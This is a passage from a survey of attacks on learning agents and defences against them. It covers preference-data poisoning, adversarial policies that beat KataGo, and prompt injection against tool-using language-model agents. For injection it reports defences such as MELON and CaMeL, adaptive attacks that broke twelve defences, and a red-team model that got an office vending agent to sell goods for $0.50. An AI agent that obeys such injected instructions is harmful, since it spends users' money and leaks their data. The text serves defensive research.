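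Giving each expert an equal vote does no harm here because the honest experts are equally good. In a more varied group, a careless expert would have as much say as an excellent one. The limit also depends on there being only one liar. If two of the four experts lied together, the two honest ones could at best tie the vote, and the lie would win outright on 19% of the critical comparisons.

Fang and colleagues suggest a compromise for larger groups of workers. Their program divides the workers into subgroups, computes a weighted average in each, and takes the median of the averages. A liar with a large weight can then distort only one subgroup's average. In their tests, this greatly reduced the errors from their attacks.

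Designers can also limit how many comparisons one person answers and assign them at random. *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* shows why free choice is risky: its malicious workers select the items to label as part of the attack, without knowing how the system combines the labels. A result from Yang and colleagues' analysis of DPO gives a rough guide to the size of the limit. To reach a target policy exactly, an attacker must reverse at least

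‖g‖ / (2β)

labels, where ‖g‖ measures how strongly the clean data push training away from the target and β is a constant that the developer sets. If ‖g‖ is 10 and β is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 50 reversals, so a person who answers only 40 comparisons can't reach that target alone. The bound applies to their simplified policies, and an attacker may be satisfied with less than the full target.

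Another option is to limit the influence of individual comparisons. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) computes how strongly each comparison would affect training if someone reversed its label, then removes the K comparisons with the largest possible effect. The method does not try to find out which labels are false, but K must be at least as large as the number of reversed labels.

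They tested it on 160,000 comparisons with 30% of the labels reversed, which they describe as a severe stress test. They measured the damage by the KL divergence between the policies trained on clean and attacked data, which is zero when the two are identical. When the attacker reversed the comparisons with the largest effects, the defence cut the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. The defence helped much less against the targeted attack from their earlier work. A penalty for moving far from the starting policy gave a divergence of 0.130 by itself and 0.118 combined with the removal.

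An attacker who knows this defence can lie only about comparisons outside the top K, so that the defence removes only clean data and the lies remain. The score also measures how different two replies are, not how much is at stake. A dangerous reply may differ from a safe one by a single word, and that comparison would probably stay in the data. If the critical comparisons do have the largest scores, the defence removes every honest answer about them along with the lies, and the policy must learn about these cases from another source.

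Developers can train models for some tasks without preference labels. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* points out that a method called GRPO can train a language model on rewards from fixed rules, such as whether a result is verifiably correct, so there are no such labels to poison. This works for arithmetic or for programs with tests, but no such rule is available for considerate driving.

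## Go programs and simulated fighters beaten by legal moves

An attacker who shares an agent's environment can train a policy solely to make that particular agent do badly, using moves that any player could make. Researchers call this an adversarial policy. Unlike a lying expert, a hacked teammate or a drifting position report, it doesn't need to give the agent false information.

### A blocker that never stands up

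In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tried this on simulated robots that compete in pairs. In one contest, You Shall Not Pass, two humanoid robots start face to face. The runner wins if it reaches the finish line, and otherwise the blocker wins. Another team had already trained both robots for at least 680 million steps by self-play, in which agents improve by playing against copies or earlier versions of each other.

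Gleave and colleagues kept the runner's policy fixed and trained a new blocker against it. With the runner fixed, the contest becomes an ordinary single-agent problem. If the blocker takes action b in state s, the next state follows

T_b(s, b) = T(s, b, r), with r drawn from π_runner(· | s)

where T gives the probabilities of the next state and r is the runner's action. For the blocker, the runner is part of the surroundings, like the floor, and a standard learning algorithm can search for behaviour that makes it fail. The attacker has to play against the runner many times but doesn't need its parameters. Training took 20 million steps, less than 3% of the runner's own, or about eight hours on four processor cores.

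The original blocker won 47% of its games, while the new one won 86% without ever standing up. It drops to the ground and lies in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner by replacing those readings with fixed values typical of the start of a game. The table shows how often the runner won.

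| | Normal blocker | Adversarial blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Runner observes the blocker | 53% | 14% |
| Runner is blind to the blocker | 22% | 99% |

A runner that could not see the blocker did worse against a normal blocker but won almost every game against the adversarial one. So the adversarial blocker won by influencing what the runner observed, even though every number in that observation was true. The attacker had to find the particular positions that made this runner fail, since a blocker that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games.

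In a humanoid sumo contest, a robot that falls loses, so the attacker can't lie down. The attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring, and one of the three victims fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The attacker won 62% and 45% of games against the other two, less than ordinary opponents did. The attack worked much worse on four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that this is because the attacker controls fewer of the numbers the victim observes (15 instead of 24), though a four-legged robot is also harder to topple.

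Gleave and colleagues then retrained the runner against the adversarial blocker, whose win rate fell to about 10%. A runner that practised only against this blocker forgot how to handle the normal one. Mixing the two opponents largely avoided that, though the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. When they trained new attackers against the retrained runners, these won at least as often as the first attacker had. The new attackers lay flat and tripped the runner, which the researchers saw as some progress because tripping is at least a physical way to stop someone.

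### The ring that KataGo misjudges

These robots were not very skilled, so their weakness might have come from poor training. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which plays far better than any human.

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The Go program KataGo explores possible continuations before each move, using a neural network that rates moves and estimates the chance of winning. The number of visits measures how much it explores. Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

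The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read the network's parameters. It started with random play and trained against successively later versions of KataGo, then against the latest version with increasing amounts of search. It learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas an ordinary Go program would predict replies as if its opponent played the way it does.

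Training the first attacker took 20 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day of computing on a V100 graphics card), or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting KataGo to pass too early. Two consecutive passes end the game, and the attacker was ahead at that point under the scoring rules for computer Go. After Wang and colleagues added a rule that forbids KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

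Repeating the training against the patched program took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The new attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, about 2,400 times as much search, which would take more than an hour per move on high-end home equipment.

The attacker lets KataGo build a large ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, and meanwhile surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could easily escape by capturing the small group inside. But for most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the attacker captures the ring.

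Human amateurs notice the danger and beat the attacker, which is otherwise a very weak player. Humans can also copy its strategy. A Go expert on the team studied the recorded games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat anybody. Without further training, the attacker also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

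### Three attempts at a repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo at only 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, again with a ring.

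In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. The team included several of the researchers behind the original attack. The table compares an earlier attacker with one trained specifically against the defended program. The visit counts are KataGo's, and the last column gives only the training added to the attacker each one started from.

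| Defence | Earlier attacker's wins | New attacker's wins | Extra GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built positions, May 2023 | 0% (32 visits) | 47% (4,096 visits) | 1,155 |
| Hand-built positions, May 2024 | 3% (4,096 visits) | 75% (4,096 visits) | 293 |
| Nine rounds of retraining | About 3% (300 visits) | 59% (4,096 visits) | 1,005 |
| Transformer network | 2.5% (512 visits) | 78% (65,536 visits) | 409 |

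**Hand-built positions.** KataGo's December 2023 version had trained for a year with hand-built positions, but new attackers still beat it. One won 65% of games at 4,096 visits with a ring whose inside nearly always had the same shape. Another won 91% at 512 visits without any ring. It led KataGo to give away two stones. KataGo would normally have captured one stone back, but that would have repeated an earlier position, which the rules forbid, so a doomed group of the attacker's stones survived. KataGo's network receives a marker for each move that this rule forbids, so it had the information it needed.

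Wu added positions from both attacks to the training in February 2024. By May, the first attacker won only 3% of its games and the second lost all 200. Tseng and colleagues then trained a third attacker, which builds a larger, oblong ring. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and still won 56% at 65,536 visits.

Positions written by hand cover only attacks that someone has thought of. In the second defence, Tseng and colleagues repeatedly alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the latest KataGo. When KataGo was training, 18% of its games were against the attacker and the rest were self-play, to preserve its general skill.

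In each round, KataGo soon won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the attacker it was training against, and it kept beating the attackers from earlier rounds. But the ninth attacker won 59% of games against the final KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. All nine attackers used rings, which differed in size, position and contents. A human would see these as variations on one trick, and anyone who could beat one attacker could almost certainly beat them all. KataGo's training evidently did not carry over from one variation to the next.

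The hardened program was also weaker at ordinary Go. The unhardened KataGo it started from beat it in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits.

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. Wu suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method might fail on large groups. A transformer can relate distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play, and at 32,768 visits it played at about the level of top human players. The original attacker, which had not been trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits.

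This makes it unlikely that convolution is the main cause, but their transformer had only 563 GPU-days of training, compared with 41,511 for the KataGo of May 2024, and they don't rule out that a much deeper one would do better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combines convolutional and transformer networks. Tseng and colleagues say the result is more robust on a set of ring positions but still vulnerable.

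### Bystanders

*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (October 2025) studies attackers that are neutral third parties, such as other cars on a motorway or StarCraft II units that belong to neither army. Unlike an opponent in Go, they aren't playing against the victims, and they can't damage them directly.

These attackers don't know the victims' rewards and see only part of the map, so they have no obvious signal to learn from. The researchers gave them one by training a network M to estimate a reward from each observation oₜ. After each episode they adjust M to reduce

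(R − Σₜ M(oₜ))²

where R is large if the victims failed and zero if they succeeded. The network thereby spreads the final result over the individual steps, and the attackers can learn which of their actions contributed to it.

In a StarCraft battle between two armies of eight, the victims' win rate fell from 95% to 8%. On a simulated motorway with three victims, three attackers and two other cars, the success rate fell from 100% to 12%, and at an intersection it fell from 72% to 28%.

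The study has no equivalent of the blindfold test, so it can't distinguish confusion from obstruction. Three cars can make a motorway hard for any driver to use. The StarCraft victims also trained around neutral units that moved at random, so they had no reason to prepare for neutral units that moved with a purpose.

Retraining the victims against three fixed attackers on one StarCraft map raised their win rate under attack from 0% to 80%, but their win rate without an attack fell from 95% to 35%. This drop in normal play was much larger than KataGo's or the runner's.

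PATROL, a defence that treats training as a game between the agent and its attacker, did better in a one-on-one battle. The victim won 82% of games under attack and 98% without an attack. When the attackers were retrained and their number changed, it won 38%. The researchers count this as a failure because the defender had to know the attacker in advance, but 38% is far above the 4% an undefended victim won on the same map. With CAMP, a certified defence against altered observations, the victim won 6%.

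### True observations and unusual play

No consistency check can expose these attacks, because the agent's observations are true. The blocker really is lying on the ground, and its movements obey the simulator's physics. A second camera would show the same scene, and honest teammates would confirm it. The attacker only influences which situations the agent faces, so a check would find no discrepancy apart from noise.

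A detector could instead look for unusual play. Gleave and colleagues recorded the activity inside a victim's network while it faced a normal opponent and fitted a statistical model to the recordings. They then used the model to calculate how probable the activity caused by other opponents was. The adversarial policies caused the least probable activity, so an alarm for improbable activity would have caught them.

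But opponents that moved at random scored almost as low, and the runner beat them over 99% of the time. In the sumo contest, even normal opponents looked as improbable as random movement if they were new to the model. A detector strict enough to flag the attacker would also flag many of these normal opponents. The attackers in these tests were rewarded only for winning, so nothing in their training encouraged them to look normal. An informed attacker could add a penalty for improbable activity, as Carlini and Wagner did against image detectors. Gleave and colleagues did not try this, so their results don't show how much of the 86% such an attacker would lose.

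The agent also needs something useful to do after an alarm. The runner could stop observing its opponent, and a car could slow down and leave more room. A Go program can't ignore its opponent's stones, but it could search more, which reduced every attacker's win rate to some degree, or leave the game to a human. KataGo's own estimate of its chance of winning is no use as an alarm, since it stays above 99% until the ring of stones is nearly lost.

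Tseng and colleagues suggest that defenders watch for attackers training against the victim. An attacker has to play the victim many times before finding a weakness, and a defender who updates the victim during that period could keep fixing its weaknesses. This works only if the attacker practises on the defender's own system, but anyone can download KataGo and practise in private, and a human who has studied the recorded games needs hardly any practice against the target.

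### What self-play leaves out

Self-play seems like a natural defence against such attacks because each player is trained to exploit the other's mistakes. Idealised forms of self-play provably reach a Nash equilibrium, and in a two-player zero-sum game, no opponent can exploit an equilibrium strategy.

Game theorists measure the distance from this ideal by exploitability, which is how much better the best possible opponent does than it would if both sides played perfectly. If the players take each colour equally often, perfect play by both sides gives each a 50% win rate in Go. An attacker wins 97% of games against KataGo at that level of search, so KataGo's exploitability there is at least 47 percentage points.

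In practice, self-play stops short of equilibrium because KataGo and its copy misjudge rings in the same way. They rarely attack rings in training, so the mistake doesn't lose games. Tseng and colleagues consider this the most likely explanation now that convolution seems not to be the cause, although they also mention a general weakness of deep learning. They have not tested the self-play explanation directly, which would mean training a program of similar strength by another method and attacking it in the same way.

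Self-play also works best if the players can be ranked, so that whoever beats the champion is a better player. The attacks break this ranking, since the Go attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats every human, and human amateurs beat the attacker. In games like rock-paper-scissors, where every choice loses to another, the safest strategy is to mix choices at random.

The runner's four win rates imply that if it is blind in a randomly chosen third of its games, it wins about 43% against either blocker. That is ten points less than it wins against the normal blocker when it can always see, but its worst result rises from 14% to 43%. This holds only for these two blockers, and an attacker could train a third against this mixed strategy.

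Some training methods extend this idea by maintaining a population of strategies, much as Xue and colleagues did with message filters. Both Go teams recommend these methods, along with others that aim directly for an equilibrium and have produced strong programs for poker and the board game Stratego. Neither team tried them on Go, where they would require a lot of computation.

### Does retraining at least make attacks expensive?

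Retraining that doesn't stop every attack may still be worthwhile if it makes attacks require enough compute, and there is good evidence that it increases the compute needed. The original attacker won 97% of games at 4,096 visits after 2,223 GPU-days. Against KataGo after nine rounds of retraining, an attacker that began from an early stage of the original and had no access to the intermediate versions won only 4% at the same number of visits after 1,401 GPU-days, and had stopped improving. The ninth attacker did much better, but the training behind it totaled 7,337 GPU-days, more than three times the original's.

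Learning to resist a known attack also takes little compute. Over the nine rounds, training KataGo took 282 GPU-days and training the attackers took 5,114, or 18 times as much. This ratio understates the defender's compute, because the defender also had to train the attackers of the first eight rounds (about 4,110 GPU-days) to have something to train against. If those attackers leak, somebody else can start from the eighth and train the ninth with another 1,005 GPU-days.

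The compute needed for an attack doesn't rise reliably either. Tseng and colleagues trained the same initial attacker against the December 2023 and May 2024 versions of KataGo. Training against the December version took 1,098 extra GPU-days. Training against the May version, which had more practice against rings, took 293, and the attacker won more often. They attribute the difference to a slow training schedule and bad luck in the first case. That may be right, but it means we can't infer much about the minimum compute an attack needs from one that used a lot. At 512 visits, already well above human level, the attacker that stalled at 4% won 81% of its games.

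Even the largest computing requirements are modest. Twenty graphics cards deliver 293 GPU-days in about two weeks, and the computation has to be done only once. A human expert reproduced several of the attacks on the defended programs by hand, as he had done with the first attack.

Retraining is therefore most useful to a defender who keeps the program and its practice opponents private, can run plenty of search, and loses little in any single game. A carmaker is in a worse position because its cars have a fraction of a second for each decision, anyone who buys one can practise against it, and a single successful attack may kill somebody. Judging by the StarCraft result, a car trained to handle hostile road users may also drive worse when there are none.

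## Language-model agents that check for injected instructions by running twice

Some language-model agents read email and web pages for their users and act on the contents. An attacker can reach such an agent by sending an email or publishing a web page, which anyone is allowed to do, just as any Go player is allowed to build a ring of stones.

A language-model agent is built around a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a given text. Developers connect the model to tools, which are functions for tasks such as searching the web, looking up a calendar entry or sending an email. When the model writes a tool call (the name of a tool and its inputs), ordinary software executes it and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes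 a browser agent that views web pages and clicks and types in them as its user would.

The model is the agent's policy. Its observation is the text so far, including the user's request and the results of earlier tool calls, and its action is the next message or tool call. Developers usually apply reinforcement learning after the model has learned from ordinary text. They let it attempt many tasks and reward it for completing them, which makes the calls that led to success more likely.

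The user's request and the tool results reach the model as one stream of text. If an email contains a sentence worded as an instruction, the model may carry it out, even though the user never gave it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, as opposed to direct injection, in which the person chatting with the model tries to override the developer's instructions. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *MELON* that the injected task may be legitimate in itself. Sending a file to a colleague is harmless if the user asked for it, so a filter that examines only the content has little evidence of an attack.

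### A second run without the request

Their defence, MELON, is based on the premise that once an injection succeeds, the agent's next action hardly depends on the user's request.

P(next action | request, earlier actions, tool results) ≈ P(next action | tool results)

MELON therefore runs the model a second time at each step. This masked run receives the same tool results, but MELON replaces the real request with a neutral one, such as a request to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it. If both runs produce similar tool calls, MELON raises an alarm and stops the agent before the call takes effect. Lin and colleagues' game agents also ran their policy twice, but their detector raised an alarm when the two results differed.

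Suppose a user asks when the next meeting starts, and a calendar entry contains an instruction to email the guest list to a stranger. If the injection works, the real run calls the email tool with the stranger's address. The masked run contains the same calendar entry, so it probably makes the same call, whereas without the injection it would only write a summary.

In the real run, the agent may answer the user's question first and turn to the injected task later, so MELON keeps a list of every call from the masked runs. It converts each call into numbers that represent its meaning and raises an alarm if the similarity between a real call and any call on the list exceeds 0.8. Zhu and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9, and the share of successful attacks stayed at about 1%. When they compared the accompanying text as well as the calls, that share rose to 17%, because the agent phrases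 its messages differently in the two runs even when it makes the same call.

MELON was tested on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated banking, travel, office and workplace-chat tasks. Combining these tasks with various attackers' goals gives 629 attack cases. The attackers used four fixed wordings. With GPT-4o, MELON cut the average attack success rate from 16.06% to 0.24%, and the rate for the most effective wording from 51.03% to 0.95%.

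The agent also became less useful when there was no attack, completing 66 of the 97 tasks instead of 78. Nine tasks caused false alarms, and in all nine the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions stored elsewhere, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues reasonably argue that these requests are real security risks, but a user who wants the to-do list done still has to do it by hand. MELON also roughly doubles the cost of running the model.

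Of 66 attacks that MELON missed across three models, 48 did their harm through the agent's answer, for instance by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase. MELON compares only tool calls, so it can't catch these.

The paper's full title calls the defence provable. The proof concerns a version with n masked runs, each with a different neutral request, which averages the n similarity scores. If the expected score μ for an attack is above the threshold θ, the probability of missing it is at most

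exp(−2n(μ − θ)²)

With 100 masked runs, μ = 0.7 and θ = 0.5, this is 0.034% (the paper prints 0.018%). But μ depends on the injected text, which the attacker writes. If the attacker finds a text for which μ is below θ, more masked runs make a miss more likely. The proof assumes that attacks look alike in both runs, which an informed attacker would try to change.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

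Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences, including MELON. Some of the twelve add wording that emphasises the user's request, some train the model on known attacks, and some filter text with a separate model. MELON is one of those that rely on a secret, since it works best if the attacker doesn't know about the masked run.

They used four kinds of search. One followed gradients, as attacks on image classifiers do. Another trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning. The third was an evolutionary search, in which a language model repeatedly revised the most promising attempts. The fourth was a contest for human attackers, with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

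Against MELON on the model Llama 3.3, the evolutionary search succeeded in 76% of cases without any information about the defence. When Nasr and colleagues gave it full information about the paper and the code, it quickly found injections that took effect in the real run but not in the masked one, and it succeeded in 95% of cases. The table shows the results for four models and uses the 95% figure for Llama 3.3 with MELON.

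| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, MELON | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, MELON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 89% | 74% | 58% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 71% | 72% | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 | 100% | 95% | 57% | 58% |
| Meta SecAlign | 96% | 84% | 73% | 60% |

These rates aren't directly comparable with Zhu and colleagues' figures, because the search could make up to 800 attempts per case and needed only one success, whereas they tried each fixed wording once. But MELON did not make the search much harder. On Llama 3.3, the median number of attempts before the first success was 14 without a defence and 13 with MELON. On GPT-5 Mini, it rose from 58 to 110.

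Nobody told the human participants which defences they might be facing, and they still produced 69 successful injections against MELON. With one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the success rate per attempt fell from 11.1% without MELON to 0.4% with it, but with one version of GPT-5 it was 1.9% without MELON and 2.4% with it. A low rate protects an agent only if the attacker has few attempts. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the contest and the evolutionary search covered, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

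The other defences also failed. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 trained on known attacks, but the search raised this to 96%. PIGuard, the most resistant of the four filters, did better than MELON on all four models. But it still let 71% of attacks through with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

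GPT-5 Mini with no added defence resisted the search better than any of the other three models did with MELON. That suggests the model's own training matters more than a check added afterwards. Nasr and colleagues note that in image classification, adversarial training has made models meaningfully robust only when the attacks were optimised during training.

### Training the attacker and the defender together

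*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to tool-using agents. The defender is Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small language model, and the attacker starts from the same model. The attacker inserts text at certain places in the tool results. It can do this several times during one task and adjust each attempt to what the defender has done so far.

The defender's reward at the end of a task is

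- 1 if it completes the task and the attack fails,
- −0.2 if it doesn't complete the task and the attack fails,
- −1 if the attack succeeds, whether or not it completes the task.

The −0.2 discourages a defender from staying safe by doing nothing. In *CoER*, the attacker earns 1 for a success and 0.05 for a failed attempt in the right format, so it gains nothing extra if the defender merely fails at its task. In *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), a similar method, the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's average reward, so the attacker is also rewarded for making the defender less useful.

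Both sides train against current and earlier opponents, so that the defender doesn't forget old attacks. In a final stage, Zhang and colleagues ran the trained attackers against two larger models, kept the runs in which these models completed the task safely, and trained the defender to imitate those runs. The table shows the results, where "safe completion" means that the agent finished the user's task and the attack failed.

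| Training | Attack success | Safe completion under attack | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the above | 41.3% | 39.6% | 77.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, fixed attacks | 31.0% | 46.7% | 75.6% |
| Co-training, current opponents only | 28.1% | 52.9% | 80.0% |
| Co-training, current and earlier opponents | 25.8% | 54.8% | 79.2% |
| The same, then imitation | 0.2% | 76.2% | 80.5% |

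With co-training alone, a quarter of the attacks still succeeded, only about five percentage points fewer than with training on fixed attacks. Most of the protection came with the imitation stage, but imitation worked much better when combined with co-training. In a separate comparison, attacks succeeded 15.0% of the time against a defender that skipped co-training and imitated demonstrations made under fixed attacks. Using the co-trained attackers to collect the demonstrations lowered this rate to 6.0%, and starting from the co-trained defender as well lowered it to 0.25%.

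Imitation works only if the teacher already resists the attacks. One of the two teachers, GLM-5.2, had an attack success rate of only 0.42% in the same test. A company training the most robust model available has no such teacher.

Zhang and colleagues then continued training an attacker against the finished defender, the test that KataGo repeatedly failed. The attacker's success rate never exceeded 0.59%. They also gave four stored attackers two attempts each, and at least one of the eight attempts succeeded in 5.0% of cases. These are good results, but they have two limitations. Eight attempts is fewer than the medians of 13 to 110 attempts in Nasr and colleagues' search, and all the attackers came from the same base model as the defender.

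A different attacker, GPT-5.4, did better on the AgentLAB benchmark, where 14.1% of the attacks it adapted succeeded against the finished defender. That compares with 37.4% before any of this training and 15.8% after co-training, so imitation added little there. The 0.2% rate therefore applies to attackers similar to those in the training, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of attackers could expose further weaknesses.

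The training did not reduce overall usefulness, but it may have reduced usefulness on some tasks. In a test on travel tasks, imitation lowered the rate of safe completion by 15 percentage points, while the attack success rate stayed at 2.9%.

### OpenAI's rates for GPT-5.6

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same approach at OpenAI on a much larger scale. The attacker, also called GPT-Red, started from the language model GPT-5.5 and trained against many defenders at once. Attackers trained against only one defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. GPT-Red's training used about as much computation as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a commercial model.

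GPT-Red can change a single tool result or a few unprotected files, and it can test attacks on the defender a limited number of times before submitting one. GPT-Red earns a reward if a valid attack succeeds, and the defender earns one if it resists the attack and completes the original task. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6.

In a test based on scenarios from a public injection contest in 2025, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 in fewer than 4% of attempts. Wallace and colleagues tested the model without the additional safeguards in OpenAI's products, so they expect real attackers to do worse. At a rate of 4%, an attacker who reached 1,000 agents would still succeed with about 40 of them.

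GPT-Red could probe GPT-5.6 during this test and study its responses. But it had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, while GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. Xue and colleagues' message filter also did well against the attacker it had trained on, until they retrained the attacker. Wallace and colleagues found that attackers trained against one defender did better against that defender and worse against others. An attacker trained against GPT-5.6 might therefore exceed 4%.

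Their other tests show how much the rate depends on the attacks. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack that people had written for the 2025 contest, though the scoring program wrongly counted one as a success. Those attacks were written against other models, by people who could not have known GPT-5.6's defences. Wallace and colleagues also tested it on especially strong attacks and unfamiliar kinds of task that they had kept out of the training. It resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these attacks, depending on the set. Some of the remaining failures may be scoring errors, but Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

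OpenAI reports that on its hardest benchmark for direct injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier.

GPT-Red also attacked a working system, an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to sell an expensive item for $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. The attacker had information about the system's general design but only incomplete information about the model and the software around it.

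### Plans that untrusted text can't change

Training makes a model less likely to follow an injection. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) instead prevents untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how it works. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a complete plan as a short program. An ordinary software interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools. When the plan needs something from an untrusted text, a second, quarantined model with no tools reads the text and returns a value.

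Suppose a user asks the agent to send the minutes of Monday's meeting to Bob, whose address is in the meeting notes. The plan is to open the notes, have the quarantined model extract the address, and send the minutes there. An injection in the notes can't add another step, because the model that wrote the plan never receives the notes. This holds for any injected text, however well informed the attacker is, provided that the request and the interpreter are trustworthy.

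The injection can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address, so CaMeL labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a policy, which could block sending private minutes to an address from an untrusted file.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all injections on AgentDojo and completed a comparable share of tasks. Nasr and colleagues did not attack it because the attack would fail in most of their scenarios, but they say such designs suit only a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce usefulness. Both assessments can be right, since AgentDojo's tools have clearly defined functions and its tasks mostly need short plans.

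Planning is much harder for an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the privileged model writes a plan with branches for everything that might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. At each branching point, the quarantined model describes the screen and the interpreter selects the branch that fits. The average plan had 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo.

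On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, their agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without this restriction. Some smaller models improved by up to 19%, probably because the planning instructions helped them.

These agents have no policies on labelled values. A policy can restrict an email tool because its inputs have a clear meaning, but a click at a point on the screen could do anything. An attacker can therefore use a fake button or notice to steer the agent into a branch that exists in the plan but does harm in the circumstances, such as opening a malicious website. Foerster and colleagues tried two cross-checks, comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model, and designed attacks that showed the limits of both. The second model looks at the same altered screen as the first, so its agreement is not independent evidence.

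Branches also cause trouble when data carries trust labels. Suppose a plan pays an invoice if an email confirms the delivery. The amount and the recipient come from the user's own records, so both are labeled as trusted, but whoever wrote the email decides whether the payment happens. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that labels which follow only the data don't protect every plan of this kind. CaMeL has a strict mode that also labels whatever depends on such a decision. A policy could then block the payment, but it would also block payments after honest confirmations unless someone approved them.

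FIDES, a related design, calls the planner again after each step but hides the contents of the tool results from it. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), FIDES deliberately does not track secrets that influence a decision in the plan, which leaves a similar gap.

Some tasks can't follow a fixed plan. *Twin Agent* (2026) gives the example of software engineering, where an agent has to keep inspecting files, running commands and reading the results to find out what to do next. *Twin Agent* proposes passing a compressed version of the untrusted information to the privileged model. This restores some flexibility but reopens a channel that CaMeL closes.

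The to-do list that caused MELON's false alarms is an even clearer case, because the user wants the agent to take its instructions from a web page, and a plan written beforehand can't contain them. A designer can still limit which tools the agent may use for the list, for example by allowing calendar entries but requiring the user's approval for payments. Anyone who can edit the page could then fill the calendar with false appointments, but couldn't spend the user's money without the user's approval.

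## Robot-control agents trained and certified against the worst case

Requiring a user's approval for payments limits the harm an injected instruction can do, even if nobody notices the injection. Nobody can approve every movement of a walking robot, so designers have to build the protection into its policy. They train the policy to keep earning reward despite any false readings within a set limit, and some also prove a lower bound on the reward it will earn, so the protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

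Most comparisons use simulated robots. Hopper is a single hopping leg, Walker2d a pair of walking legs, and HalfCheetah a flat two-legged animal that runs. All three earn reward mainly for moving forward. At each step Hopper receives 11 readings, such as joint angles and speeds, and the other two receive 17. The usual perturbation budget lets an attacker change every normalised reading at every step, by up to 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.15 for HalfCheetah.

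### False states in the decision process

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), a different team from the one that wrote *CoER*, extended the Markov decision process to include such an attacker in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. Their state-adversarial Markov decision process is a tuple (S, A, B, R, p, γ), where p gives the probabilities of the next state. The new element is B, where B(s) is the set of false states that the attacker may show when the true state is s. The attacker picks one of them, ν(s), and the agent acts on it.

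For a fixed policy, the worst-case value of a state is the expected return from there on if the attacker always makes the most harmful choice. It satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

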